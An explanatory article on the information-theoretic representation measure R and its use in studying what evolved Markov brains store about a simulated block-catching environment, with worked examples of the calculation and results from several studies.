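# The representation measure R and what evolved Markov brains know about their environment

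## What is a Markov brain, and why measure what it represents?

A Markov brain is a small network of binary nodes and logic gates that steers a simulated agent. A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, produces the wiring. It starts with random networks and, over thousands of generations, copies and mutates the ones whose agents do best at some task. The resulting networks are often hard to understand, but researchers studying cognition can record every node, sensor reading and feature of the surrounding world at every time step, which they can't do with animal brains.

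The representation measure R, computed from such recordings, is the number of bits that an agent's internal states carry about its environment beyond what its sensors show at that moment. In *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks* (2013; preprint 2012), Marstaller, Hintze and Adami gave the measure its current form and applied it to evolved brains. In *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems* (2015), Schossau, Adami and Hintze repeat a looser description of R, "what a brain knows about its world with its eyes closed".

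Such a number is useful because behaviour can be a poor guide to what goes on inside an agent. An agent that catches falling objects might do it by reflex, stepping left whenever a left-hand sensor fires. Or it might keep track of something it can no longer see, such as which way the object was drifting a moment ago. Someone who watches only the catches may be unable to tell the difference. Schossau and colleagues point out that an agent can score well using sensor readings alone, and that an agent can hold information about an approaching threat and never act on it. Agents with equal scores can also work differently inside. In *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), a study of simulated agents with Markov brains, 13 of 50 evolved strains reached a perfect score on a block-catching task, but their strategies, logic and wiring differed.

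### The dispute behind the measure

Long before anyone defined R, roboticists and philosophers were arguing about whether intelligent behaviour needs internal representations of the world. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Rodney Brooks argued that robots could do without a central processor that reasons over an explicit description of the environment. He proposed a "subsumption architecture", a stack of simple layers that each produce some behaviour and connect directly to the world and to the other layers. Critics often took this as a rejection of all internal representation. Brooks later called that criticism invalid, in a passage quoted in the historical study *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*. He said that he accepted partial models of the world, and had objected only to explicit representations of goals and to traditional AI schemes that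 match things in the world one-to-one with entries in the machine.

The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied in 1994 that the robots had faced the wrong sort of problem. In every showcase, they argued, the surroundings supplied a signal that could drive the behaviour directly. They called a problem "representation-hungry" when its target is absent, or when the target gives off signals too varied and unruly to act on directly. Facchin reconstructs the argument in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, including its example of an absent target. A macaque avoids fights with a rival it has seen grooming a high-ranking female, because the female is likely to take the rival's side, and it keeps avoiding that rival long after the grooming has stopped. Facchin illustrates the unruly sort of target with the pope's belongings, which share no common stimulus that marks them out,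 since a ring and a robe look nothing alike. Clark and Toribio's point was that nobody had yet explained such cases without representations, though they did not claim that representations are strictly necessary.

Facchin, an anti-representationalist, argues that the challenge rests on a false empirical assumption, namely that the information an agent needs is generally missing from its surroundings. This assumption is hard to test for a wild macaque, because no one can list all the information available in its surroundings. Such a list is possible for a simulated world of 400 squares, which is a large part of the appeal of studying the question in very simple agents.

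Clark and Toribio took their notion of representation from the philosopher John Haugeland. For Haugeland, a system represents if it coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present by using a stand-in that belongs to a general representational scheme. Facchin objects that mentioning a representational scheme makes this definition circular. Marstaller and colleagues kept the stand-in but dropped the scheme. They use the example of a digital camera to argue that an internal state can match the environment without representing it. The pattern in the camera corresponds closely to the scene, but it is completely determined by the light on the chip and has no effect on the camera's future state. So they count internal states as representing only to the extent that those states carry information about the environment that the current sensor state lacks. They also follow Haugeland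 in holding that representations can be wrong, since a stored bit, unlike a sensor's current state, can go out of date.

They argue that Brooks's programme had stalled after 20 years because robots without representations can handle only problems that are not representation-hungry. They also accept that engineers have had great trouble building good internal models by hand. Evolution offered a way around both difficulties, provided one could measure what it produced.

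### Information, with a coin

The measurement comes from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon set out in 1948. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before anyone measures it. If a variable X takes the state x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

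Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a clerk writes the result on a card. The mutual information between the coin and the card is the amount by which reading the card reduces uncertainty about the coin. In symbols, I(X:Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. The mutual information is 1 bit if the clerk is always right, 0.53 bits if the clerk makes a mistake one time in ten, and zero if the clerk writes at random.

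Conditional mutual information, I(X:Y|Z), measures how much information Y adds about X when Z is already known. Suppose X is the result of a fair coin toss, Y is a card that correctly records it, and Z is the view of the table. If the coin is visible, the card adds 0 bits. If a cup covers the coin, the card adds 1 bit. If the cup covers the coin on a random half of the tosses, the card adds half a bit on average. R is the same quantity, I(E:M|S), with the environment E in place of the coin, the internal states M in place of the card, and the sensors S in place of the view.

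### Nodes, gates and genomes

*Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011) was the first published article to use these networks. The fullest description of the method is *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017), which traces the name to hidden Markov models, statistical models in which a system moves between states that an observer cannot see directly.

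The brains in the 2013 study have 16 nodes, each either on (1) or off (0). Four are sensors, which take their values from the world. Two are motors. The agent moves left when only the first motor is on, moves right when only the second is on, and stands still when both are on or both are off. The remaining ten are hidden nodes, which have no direct connection to the world.

The nodes only hold values, and gates do the computing. Each gate reads one to four nodes and writes to one to four nodes. Its truth table lists the output for every possible input, so a gate with four inputs has a table of 16 rows. In the general design, a row can give probabilities for several outputs, but Marstaller and colleagues used only deterministic gates for this task, with one output per row. A unit in a conventional artificial neural network adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed curve, whereas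 a Markov gate can apply any logical function to the nodes it reads.

In each update, the world first sets the sensor nodes. All gates then read the current node values at the same time and write their outputs into a fresh copy of the node list. If two gates write to the same node, it becomes 1 if either writes a 1 (newer software adds the values instead). Any node that no gate writes to returns to 0. The motor nodes then determine the agent's move, and the world advances before the next update. Gates can also read the motor nodes, which gives the brain access to its last move.

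Hintze and colleagues illustrate truth tables with a gate that has two inputs and two outputs. The first output is the AND of the inputs, on only if both inputs are on. The second is the XOR, on if exactly one of them is. Suppose that this gate reads a sensor and a hidden node, and that it writes the AND to a motor and the XOR back to the same hidden node. Let the sensor detect something at the first step, nothing at the second, and something again at the third:

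| Step | Sensor | Hidden node | Motor after update (AND) | Hidden node after update (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sensor reading is the same at steps 1 and 3, but the motor fires only at step 3 because the hidden node is already on. The node came on at the first detection, and at step 2, with nothing in view, the gate wrote the 1 back into it. Without the connection from the gate to the hidden node, the node would fall back to 0 after a single step.

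Circuits of this kind can evolve without anyone designing them. In one brain that made no mistakes on the block-catching task, Marstaller and colleagues found a hidden node, number 6, that works as what engineers call a latch. It is on at the next step if node 4 is off and either sensor 0 or node 6 itself is on. A brief signal at sensor 0 therefore switches node 6 on if node 4 is off, and node 6 stays on until node 4 turns on.

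A genome encodes the whole arrangement of gates. It is a long string of whole numbers between 0 and 255, and the program that builds the brain scans it for 42 followed by 213. This pair is called the "start codon", a term from genetics for the sequence that marks where a gene begins. The numbers after it specify, in order, how many inputs and outputs the gate has, which nodes it reads, which nodes it writes to, and what its truth table contains. If a gene extends past the end of the genome, the program continues reading from the beginning.

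The choice of codon is partly a joke, since 42 is the answer to the ultimate question in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Hintze and colleagues also give practical reasons for its form. A codon made of 0s or 1s would occur often in the probability tables and start spurious genes inside them, and a codon of three numbers would arise too rarely for new gates to appear. In their later software, 42 and 213 mark probabilistic gates, while 43 and 212 mark deterministic ones. Even a pair has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of occurring at a given position, so Marstaller and colleagues scattered four start codons through each initial genome of 5,000 numbers to give evolution some genes to start from.

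Much of a genome has no effect on the brain, because every gene reserves 256 numbers for its table, enough for the largest gate, and smaller gates leave most of that space unused. Mutations can accumulate there harmlessly. A mutation that changes how many nodes a gate reads adds or removes part of the table and leaves the rest unchanged, so a useful gate can change its connections without losing all of its logic.

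### The block-catching task

The task is a version of "active categorical perception", in which an agent has to sort objects into categories and can move to get a better view of them. Randall Beer introduced it in 1996 with agents that told circles from diamonds as the shapes fell straight down. The task used to test R therefore comes from a researcher whose analyses of simple robotic agents were, according to Facchin, among the results that first encouraged anti-representationalists. Michel van Dartel and colleagues later modified the task, and Marstaller and colleagues doubled the height of van Dartel's arena to give the agent more time to judge which way a block is moving.

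The world in the 2013 study is a grid 20 units wide and 20 high. Its sides wrap around, so anything that leaves on the right returns on the left. The agent sits on the bottom row, is six units wide and can move one unit sideways per time step. Blocks fall from the top one at a time, and each moves one row down and one unit sideways per step, keeping the same sideways direction throughout its fall. The agent should catch blocks that are two units wide and avoid those that are four units wide. It catches a block if the two overlap by at least one unit at step 20. Every brain faces all 80 combinations of the block's 20 starting positions, two sizes and two directions. The agent's starting position makes no difference because the world wraps around.

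As a baseline, an agent that never moves would get 36 of the 80 trials right, or 45%. A small block overlaps it in 7 of the 20 possible landing positions and a large block in 9, so it would catch 14 of the 40 small blocks and avoid 22 of the 40 large ones.

The difficulty lies in the agent's eyesight. It has four upward-looking sensors, two at each end of its body, with a blind gap of two units in the middle. Each sensor registers only whether some part of a block is above it. Counting the 20 horizontal positions that a block of each size can occupy relative to the agent gives the following:

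| Sensors that fire | Positions of a small block | Positions of a large block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 11 |
| One outer sensor only | 1 on each side | 1 on each side |
| Both sensors on one side | 1 on each side | 3 on each side |
| One inner sensor only | 1 on each side | 0 |
| Both inner sensors | 0 | 1 |

The sensors can produce eight patterns if left and right are counted separately, and Marstaller and colleagues note that only three of them identify the block. The block is small if a single inner sensor on either side is active alone, and large if only the two inner sensors are active. These three patterns cover only 3 of the 40 combinations of size and position. A small block can also fit entirely inside the blind gap, where it produces the same pattern as no block at all.

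None of the eight patterns shows which way the block is moving. To work that out, the agent has to compare at least two sensor readings and allow for its own motion between them, since a block does not move across the sensors if it and the agent both move right at the same speed. The agent therefore has to retain some information from the first reading until the second, and Marstaller and colleagues report that agents can solve the task only with memory.

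In later work, Schossau and colleagues kept the 20 by 20 world and its 80 trials. *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) used the same six-unit agent in a world 16 units wide and 32 high, which gives 64 starting conditions. A perfect score is therefore 80 in some studies and 64 in others, and blocks take longer to fall in the taller world.

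### Evolving a brain and tracing its ancestors

Each run of the 2013 experiment has a population of 100 genomes. Every generation, the genetic algorithm builds a brain from each genome and puts it through the 80 trials. Performance is the share of trials that the agent gets right. Selection acts on fitness, which rises more steeply than performance. The algorithm starts fitness at 1, multiplies it by 1.1 for every correct outcome and divides it by 1.1 for every wrong one. The motionless agent has a final fitness of about 0.47, and a flawless agent has about 2,050.

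The steepness matters most at high scores. Turning one more mistake into a success raises fitness by a factor of 1.21, so a brain with 80 correct outcomes can expect 21% more offspring than a brain with 79. If fitness were simply proportional to the number of correct outcomes, the advantage would be little more than 1%, which chance could easily cancel. The 2018 study used a smaller factor of 1.05, so turning a mistake into a success raises fitness by about 10%.

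Each brain's chance of being selected as a parent for the next generation is proportional to its fitness, so even the best brain may not be selected. After copying, each number in the genome has a 0.5% chance of mutating to a random value, or about 25 changes in a genome of 5,000 numbers. There is also a 2% chance that a stretch of 256 to 512 numbers is deleted and a 5% chance that a stretch of that size is copied to a random spot elsewhere. A stretch that long can contain most or all of a gene, so duplication can provide spare gates that can change while the originals keep working. Duplications are more common than deletions, so genomes tend to grow, within limits of 1,024 and 20,000 numbers. Marstaller and colleagues let each population evolve for 10,000 generations and repeated the experiment 200 times.

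To follow how the brains changed over that time, they reconstructed the line of descent. The algorithm never mixes two genomes, so every brain has exactly one parent, and the line can be traced from the most successful brain of the final generation back to the random genome that began the run. The method comes from earlier work on digital evolution by Richard Lenski and colleagues. Unlike a list of each generation's champions, many of which leave no lasting descendants, the line includes only the final brain and its ancestors, and it shows their mutations in the order they occurred.

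It hardly matters which member of the final population the line is traced back from, because lines from different members soon merge. The last few generations are less certain because they still contain variants that selection has not had time to remove, so Schossau and colleagues took their final measurements from the brain three generations before the end. An experimenter can put each ancestor on the line back into the simulated world, record its nodes alongside the falling blocks, and calculate R for every step from random network to skilled one.

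## How is R defined and calculated?

A digital camera should have an R of zero, because its memory matches the scene but adds nothing to the light readings on its chip. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of the concept of representation in philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science, starts from a looser version, in which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, even if the information is useless. A heart rate then represents excitement, and a camera's memory represents the view through its lens. The mutual information I(E:M) measures representation in this loose sense, and for the camera it is as high as it can be.

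Marstaller and colleagues avoid this result by conditioning on the sensors, and they write the definition in two ways:

R = I(E:M|S) = I(E:M) − I(E:M:S).

The second form starts with all the information that internal states and environment share, and subtracts I(E:M:S), the part that the sensors share too.

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2010) presented an earlier version of R in a short conference paper, *Measuring representation*. They related it to principal components analysis, a standard technique for finding the few directions along which a network's activity varies most. Principal components analysis requires only a record of the network's activity, but R also requires a record of the environment, E. Much of the practical difficulty in calculating R is deciding what to record as E.

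### The regions of the diagram

Marstaller and colleagues illustrate the definition with three overlapping circles, one for each variable, in which area represents entropy. The circles form seven regions. The examples below come from the block-catching task, where E is the block's size, its direction of movement and the side of the agent it is on.

| Region | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H(E\|M,S) | Uncertainty about the environment that remains after reading both brain and sensors | The direction of a block that the agent has not yet seen |
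| H(M\|E,S) | Internal activity unrelated to environment or sensors | A node that switches on and off at alternate steps |
| H(S\|E,M) | Sensor activity that neither of the others accounts for | The block's exact distance to the left, which E leaves out and the brain has not stored |
| I(E:S\|M) | Information about the environment that the sensors add to what the brain holds | A first glimpse that reveals the block's size |
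| I(S:M\|E) | Information that sensors and brain share about matters outside E | The same exact distance, once a hidden node has stored it |
| I(E:M\|S) = R | Information about the environment that the brain adds to what the sensors show | The direction of a block that has passed out of view |
| I(E:M:S) | The centre, where all three circles overlap | The block's size, when the brain has stored it and the sensors still show it |

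The circles for E and M overlap in two regions, R and the centre, which together make up I(E:M). Subtracting the centre from I(E:M) therefore leaves R. Much of a brain's activity may not count towards R. Marstaller and colleagues mention information about the brain's own past states and about imagined worlds, and both belong in the region H(M|E,S) unless they happen to correlate with the real environment.

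### From the definition to four entropies

A computer program cannot measure areas in a diagram, but it can calculate the entropy of any set of recorded states. Applied to E and M, the formula for mutual information is

I(E:M) = H(E) + H(M) − H(E,M).

Conditioning on the sensors means conditioning every term:

R = H(E|S) + H(M|S) − H(E,M|S).

Each conditional entropy is the uncertainty about a variable and the sensors together, minus the uncertainty about the sensors alone. For example, H(E|S) = H(S,E) − H(S). Making this substitution in all three terms gives

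R = [H(S,E) − H(S)] + [H(S,M) − H(S)] − [H(E,M,S) − H(S)].

Two of the three copies of H(S) are subtracted and one is added, which leaves

R = H(S,E) + H(S,M) − H(S) − H(E,M,S).

The 2013 article used a longer formula for R, subtracting I(S:E) and I(S:M) from the total correlation, H(E) + H(M) + H(S) − H(E,M,S). In the diagram, the total correlation includes each of the three two-way regions once and the centre twice. I(S:E) and I(S:M) each cover the centre and a different two-way region, so subtracting both leaves only R.

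Kirkpatrick's doctoral dissertation, *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (2021), showed that this expression reduces to the four entropies above. H(E) and H(M) cancel, so the program doesn't have to calculate them. The shorter form runs faster and is less prone to rounding errors, which matters when a genetic algorithm has to calculate R for every brain in every generation.

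### Four small cases

The cases below illustrate the formula with single bits. In each case, the environment is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Case | H(S,E) | H(S,M) | H(S) | H(E,M,S) | R | I(E:M) | I(E:M:S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: M = S = E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect memory, blank sensors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Memory right 90% of the time, blank sensors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
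| S independent of E, and M = E XOR S | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The camera has an R of 0, as intended, and adding image processing would not raise it. If M is any function of the current sensor state S, then S determines M, so H(S,M) equals H(S), H(E,M,S) equals H(S,E), and the four terms cancel.

In the second case, the coin is under the cup and the sensors are stuck at one value, so all of the memory's 1 bit counts towards R.

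The third memory is wrong one time in ten, like the clerk in the coin example. The uncertainty about whether it is right adds 0.47 bits to the joint entropy and lowers R by the same amount. Misrepresentation lowers R only when it is inconsistent. A node that always holds the opposite of the true value has an R of 1 bit, because reversing its value always gives the true one, and a node that is wrong 90% of the time has the same R as one that is right 90% of the time.

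The last case works like a cipher. The environment is the message, the sensor state is a random key, and the internal state is the encrypted text, which is 1 exactly when the message and key differ. The encrypted text alone reveals nothing about the message, so I(E:M) is 0. The key alone also reveals nothing, but the two together always determine the message, so R is 1 bit.

### When the three-way term is negative

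In the cipher case, I(E:M:S) is −1 bit. Overlapping circles can't depict this, because no region of a real diagram can have a negative area, but the arithmetic still holds. R is the total overlap between E and M, which is 0 bits, minus the −1 bit in the centre that they share with the sensors, so R is 1 bit.

R thus combines two kinds of information about the environment. One kind is present in M and absent from S, like the memory behind blank sensors. The other appears only when M and S are read together, and information theorists call it synergy. A method called partial information decomposition, which *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) applies to artificial neural networks, separates shared information into parts according to how synergistic they are. For two sources, M and S, the relations are simple:

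- I(E:M) is the information found only in M, plus the redundant information that M and S each carry on their own.
- R is the information found only in M, plus the synergy.
- I(E:M:S) is the redundant information minus the synergy.

The three-way term is positive for the camera because everything in its memory is redundant, and negative for the cipher because everything is synergy. A value of zero can mean that redundancy and synergy are both absent or that they cancel out. The entropies alone do not determine how much of R belongs to each kind, because there is one more unknown than there are equations. Separating the parts requires an additional definition of redundancy, and theorists have proposed several that give different results.

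Even simple motion produces synergy. For example, a block might start at any of three positions on a ring with equal probability, then move one position left or right with equal probability. The sensors show where the block is now, and two hidden nodes record where it was one step ago. Neither position alone gives any information about the direction, but the two together determine it. Here again I(E:M) is 0, R is 1 bit and the three-way term is −1.

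An agent in the block-catching task faces a similar problem. In their 2018 comparison of evolved networks, Hintze and colleagues reported that the three-way term is mostly negative. W. A. Phillips and Wolf Singer had named this term "coherent information" in the 1990s and assumed that evolution maximises it. Hintze and colleagues concluded that evolution maximises R instead. They credited the observation about the sign to the 2013 article, but neither article gives values for the term, so it is hard to tell how strong or general the effect is. If the sign is right, the evolved brains' R is usually larger than their I(E:M), and some of that R must be synergy.

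### Knowing with the eyes closed

Synergy is also why "what a brain knows about its world with its eyes closed" describes R only roughly. In their 2017 introduction to Markov brains, Hintze and colleagues similarly describe R as knowledge of the world "without consulting any of its sensors". Taken literally, both phrases describe I(E:M), the information available from the internal states alone. R can be lower than I(E:M), as with a camera, whose memory carries 1 bit about the scene by itself but has an R of 0. R can also be higher, because the nodes that remember a block's old position carry no information about its direction by themselves, yet their R is 1.

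R can be described in terms of an observer who watches the sensors at every step and tries to guess the state of the environment. R is the average number of bits by which also seeing the internal nodes would reduce the observer's uncertainty. The observer needs to know how the node states correlate with the environment, but not how the brain works.

The average runs over all the sensor patterns that occur, each weighted by its frequency. Measuring R doesn't involve blocking the agent's sensors, because blocking them would change the inputs to the gates and, within a few steps, the internal states too.

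R can include information that came in through the sensors. In these brains, nearly everything the hidden nodes hold about a block must have arrived that way at some point. Kirkpatrick notes that an agent's internal model can, and often does, depend on earlier inputs. *A Tale of Two Animats* conditions on the sensors to discount what has been copied from the environment at one particular time step. Information copied at an earlier step still counts if it adds something about the present that the current sensor reading does not.

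Oddly, this means that R is positive for a camera that keeps its last picture after someone covers the lens. As long as the scene has not changed completely, the stored picture provides information about it that the dark chip does not. Marstaller and colleagues had other reasons for excluding the camera. They argued that a picture has no effect on what the camera does next, and that what a system represents should depend on its goals. The formula includes neither consideration. It tests only whether M adds information to S, so other evidence is needed to show whether the system uses that information.

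### What to record as the environment

The recording covers every node and the state of the environment at every time step of every trial, which came to 1,600 records per brain in the 2013 experiment. Reading the nodes is straightforward, but researchers must decide how to describe the environment.

The block-catching world has 1,600 possible states, counting each step of each trial separately. Marstaller and colleagues did not expect a brain to distinguish them all, so they reduced the world to four yes-or-no features, or concepts:

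| Bit | Value 0 | Value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| E₀ | No sensor is active | At least one sensor is active |
| E₁ | Block is to the left of the agent, or centred above it | Block is to the right, or exactly 10 units away |
| E₂ | Block is small | Block is large |
| E₃ | Block is moving left | Block is moving right |

The additions to E₁ settle two ambiguous positions. A centred block is on neither side, and a block halfway round the 20-unit world is equally far away in both directions. The joint variable E has up to 16 states, one for each combination of the four bits. Marstaller and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of bits reflects their own view of what matters and underestimates how much there is to discover about the world. Merging states of E can lower R but never raise it, because a coarser description contains less information about the world.

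Unlike the other bits, the first bit, E₀, is a function of the sensors. The sensor states already show whether any sensor is active, so the internal states can't add information about E₀. E₀ therefore contributes nothing to R when all variables are taken from the same time step. It can contribute only if the experimenter compares the internal states with the environment at a different step.

Later studies left this bit out and kept size, side and direction. Kirkpatrick omitted it because agents in preliminary work typically did not evolve representations of whether they were under the block. Being under the block is slightly different from having an active sensor, since a small block can fit in the blind gap. However, the arithmetic alone justifies dropping the bit as the 2013 article defines it.

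Three fair bits can carry at most 3 bits of information, and Kirkpatrick uses 3 as the maximum value of R. The true maximum is lower because R cannot exceed H(E|S), the uncertainty about the environment that remains once the sensor states are known. If the agent never moves in the 20-unit world, the block spends equal time at every horizontal position. The sensors then provide about half a bit of information about the block's size and side and none about its direction, so R is at most about 2.5 bits. An agent that moves changes this limit, because its movements determine how often a block is in view and which part of it the sensors detect.

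The list depends on the task. In the number discrimination task, which Kirkpatrick also used, an agent receives two numbers one after the other, each shown as a count of active sensors, and has to report which was larger. The environment variable consists of the two numbers and which one is larger. Some tasks have no suitable variable. Schossau and colleagues also evolved brains to produce sequences of random-looking bits, but could not use R in that experiment because there was no environment for a brain to represent.

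### Counting the states

The program calculates probabilities by counting states in the records. A state's probability is the number of steps at which it occurs divided by the total number of steps, so a sensor pattern that appears at 2 steps out of 10 has a probability of 0.2. The program does the same for combinations of states, such as a sensor pattern together with a pattern of hidden nodes. Combinations that never occur have a probability of zero and add nothing to the entropy.

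Take an imaginary log of eight steps, with one sensor, one hidden node, and the block's direction as the only feature of the environment:

| Sensor (S) | Direction (E) | Hidden node (M) | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | right | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | left | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | left | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | right | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | right | 1 | 1 |

The sensor is on at four steps and off at four, so H(S) is 1 bit. Each of the four combinations of sensor and direction occurs twice, so H(S,E) is 2 bits. The same is true of sensor and node, so H(S,M) is also 2 bits. Six combinations of all three variables occur, two with probability 1/4 and four with probability 1/8, which gives H(E,M,S) = 2.5 bits. R is therefore 2 + 2 − 1 − 2.5 = 0.5 bits. The table shows that this half-bit comes entirely from the steps when the sensor is off, because the direction can then be read from the node with certainty,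 while the node gives no information about direction when the sensor is on.

With more nodes, the program treats each complete pattern of node values as one state of M. Ten hidden nodes have 1,024 possible patterns, although a given brain may visit only a few of them. The same calculation works with a single concept in place of E, a single node in place of M, or an environment state from an earlier time step.

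### Exact values and estimates

In the original block-catching experiment, the gates are deterministic, the block's path is fixed, and the 80 trials cover every starting condition, so a second recording would be identical to the first. The counts therefore give an exact R for the recorded brain in that world, with each starting condition weighted equally. Kirkpatrick describes such counts as approximations because a brain visits only part of the possible state space during its lifetime. That caution seems unnecessary here, because a deterministic brain tested on every starting condition visits every state it can reach in the task.

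The caution is justified when the recording depends on chance or on which trials were selected. Kirkpatrick also evolved brains with probabilistic gates, added random noise to sensors, and in some experiments evaluated brains on a random subset of the 64 trials, sometimes only one. The log is then a sample, so R is an estimate, and another sample might give a different value.

Estimates from small samples tend to exaggerate the information that two variables share. Suppose the sensors are blank and a hidden node flips at random, independently of a random environment bit, so that the true R is 0. In a log of two steps, there is a 1 in 4 chance that both the bit and the node change between the steps. The counts then show a perfect match or mismatch, and the calculated R is 1 bit. In all other cases it is 0, so the estimate averages a quarter of a bit.

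Calculating R from a log of a single block-catching trial can also understate what a brain knows. The block's size and direction never change during a trial, so both have zero entropy in such a log, and R excludes any information the brain stores about them. R includes this information only when the experimenter pools records from trials with different blocks.

### Networks with continuous values

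Marstaller and colleagues also evolved artificial neural networks, in which a hidden unit can take any value between −1 and 1. To count states, they converted each value to 0 if it was negative and 1 otherwise. They offered a mathematical argument that this does not bias R, although it seems to discard a lot of detail.

The argument concerns what happens when someone divides a continuous range into small bins. Dividing it into finer bins raises the entropy, simply because there are more bins to choose from. With bins fine enough to take n bits to label, the entropy is approximately the continuous version of the entropy plus n. Let the labels for E, M and S take n_E, n_M and n_S bits. The four terms of R then acquire the following extra amounts:

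| Term | Extra amount from binning |
|---|---|
| + H(S,E) | + n_S + n_E |
| + H(S,M) | + n_S + n_M |
| − H(S) | − n_S |
| − H(E,M,S) | − n_E − n_M − n_S |

The extra amounts sum to zero. Marstaller and colleagues did the equivalent calculation with the total correlation and concluded that the discrete version of R is not biased relative to the continuous one.

The cancellation is correct in the limit of very small bins, as they acknowledge, but they used only two bins for the whole range, which can lose information. For example, a unit that settles at 0.2 for small blocks and at 0.9 for large ones distinguishes the two sizes perfectly, but both values become 1. Any rule that merges states of M can reduce the true R but never increase it. The binarised figures for neural networks are therefore best read as lower bounds, while Markov brains lose no information because their nodes are already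 binary.

### Which nodes belong to M

The 2013 article counts both hidden and motor nodes as internal states, so M covers 12 of the 16 nodes. The 2018 comparison counts only the ten hidden nodes, and Kirkpatrick also uses only hidden nodes, typically eight. Adding nodes to M can raise R or leave it the same, because extra nodes cannot reduce the information M carries about the environment. For the same brain and list of concepts, the 2013 version of R is therefore at least as large as the later, hidden-only version.

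There is a case for including the motor nodes, because gates can read them and, as Marstaller and colleagues point out, a brain can use them as memory. A measure restricted to hidden nodes would miss anything stored in the motor nodes.

The drawback of including motor nodes in M is that R could be positive for an agent that acts purely by reflex. In the notation of the 2013 article, gates read node values at one step and the results appear in the nodes at the next, so the recorded motor values reflect the sensors one step earlier. If a brain without hidden nodes moves left whenever a left-hand sensor fires, its motor nodes preserve a trace of the previous sensor reading, which together with the current reading could reveal the block's direction. Restricting M to hidden nodes removes the motor nodes' contribution to R, but a hidden node that merely receives the previous step's sensor reading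 would still contribute, even if no gate ever reads that node.

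## Does R rise as brains evolve to perform better?

Before evolving any networks, Marstaller and colleagues generated 100,000 Markov brains and 100,000 artificial neural networks from random genomes and measured the performance and R of each. High performance was very rare in both types. The two types performed about equally well and had similar values of R, so neither started the evolution experiment with an advantage.

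The neural networks had 16 nodes, like the Markov brains, and a genome in nearly the same format. Each gene described a "neuronal gate", which passes the weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped curve and writes the result, a number between −1 and 1, to one or more nodes. Ordinary neural networks have fixed layers, but a neuronal gate can connect any nodes, so evolution could rewire these networks as well as the Markov brains.

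Marstaller and colleagues ran 200 populations of each type for 10,000 generations and calculated R for the ancestors on every line of descent.

| Result | Markov brains | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached perfect performance | 18 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Best performance | 80 of 80 trials | 77 of 80 trials |
| Mean R over the generations | Rose | Rose, but to a lower level |
| Correlation between R and performance across finished runs | 0.55 | −0.10 |

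The neural networks were still improving when the experiment stopped, so given more time, more of them might have caught up with the Markov brains. Marstaller and colleagues also warn against comparing how fast the two types evolve. A mutation to a weight has a different effect from a mutation to a truth table, and the best mutation rate probably differs too.

Even among Markov brains, most populations get stuck at about 80% of the maximum score, which is why Schossau and colleagues call the task deceptive. Any further improvement requires mutations that first make the brain perform worse, and selection tends to remove those.

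R stayed fairly low in absolute terms. *A Tale of Two Animats* puts the level reached in the 2013 experiment at about 0.6 bits, and infers that agents need little information about these categories beyond what their sensors provide. That inference may go too far, because R is averaged over the whole fall of the block, including the early steps before the agent has seen anything. The published curve also averages all 200 lines, 182 of which never produced a perfect brain. A skilled brain could hold well over 0.6 bits when it has to choose.

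### A rise over time and a correlation across runs

Marstaller and colleagues conclude that R increases with fitness during evolution "independently of the system used". The table supports this across generations, since mean R and mean performance both rose in both types of network. Among the finished runs, however, a higher R went with better performance only in Markov brains.

The table gives Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. It is 1 if ranking the runs by R gives the same order as ranking them by performance, −1 if it gives the reverse order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Because only the order matters, replacing performance with the steeper fitness score used in selection would give the same result.

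Four imaginary runs show how R can rise everywhere without any correlation across runs:

| Run | Correct trials, start to end | R in bits, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 to 60 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| B | 40 to 65 | 0.05 to 0.35 |
| C | 40 to 70 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| D | 40 to 75 | 0.05 to 0.30 |

Performance and R increase in all four runs, but the correlation between their final values is exactly zero, so run B's final R, the highest of the four, doesn't help predict how well it performs.

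The correlation across runs is the stricter test. Anything that grows steadily during evolution, probably including genome length, will appear to rise with performance along a line of descent. Neighbouring ancestors on a line are also nearly identical, so they don't count as independent evidence. For this reason, Edlund and colleagues did not test significance on points from the same line and used only the final brain of each run.

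For Markov brains, the correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance (P = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷). It is moderate, since a rank correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation in the rankings. For neural networks, the correlation of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero (P = 0.15). With 200 runs, the margin of error is about ±0.14, which rules out a correlation as strong as the one in Markov brains.

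Marstaller and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because Markov brains form memories more easily than neural networks do. A single Markov gate can compute XOR, the function that kept the hidden node switched on in the earlier example of a gate with memory, but a neural network needs several gates in succession to compute it. On this account, it is harder for neural networks to store facts about the environment, which Markov brains store readily and use to make good decisions.

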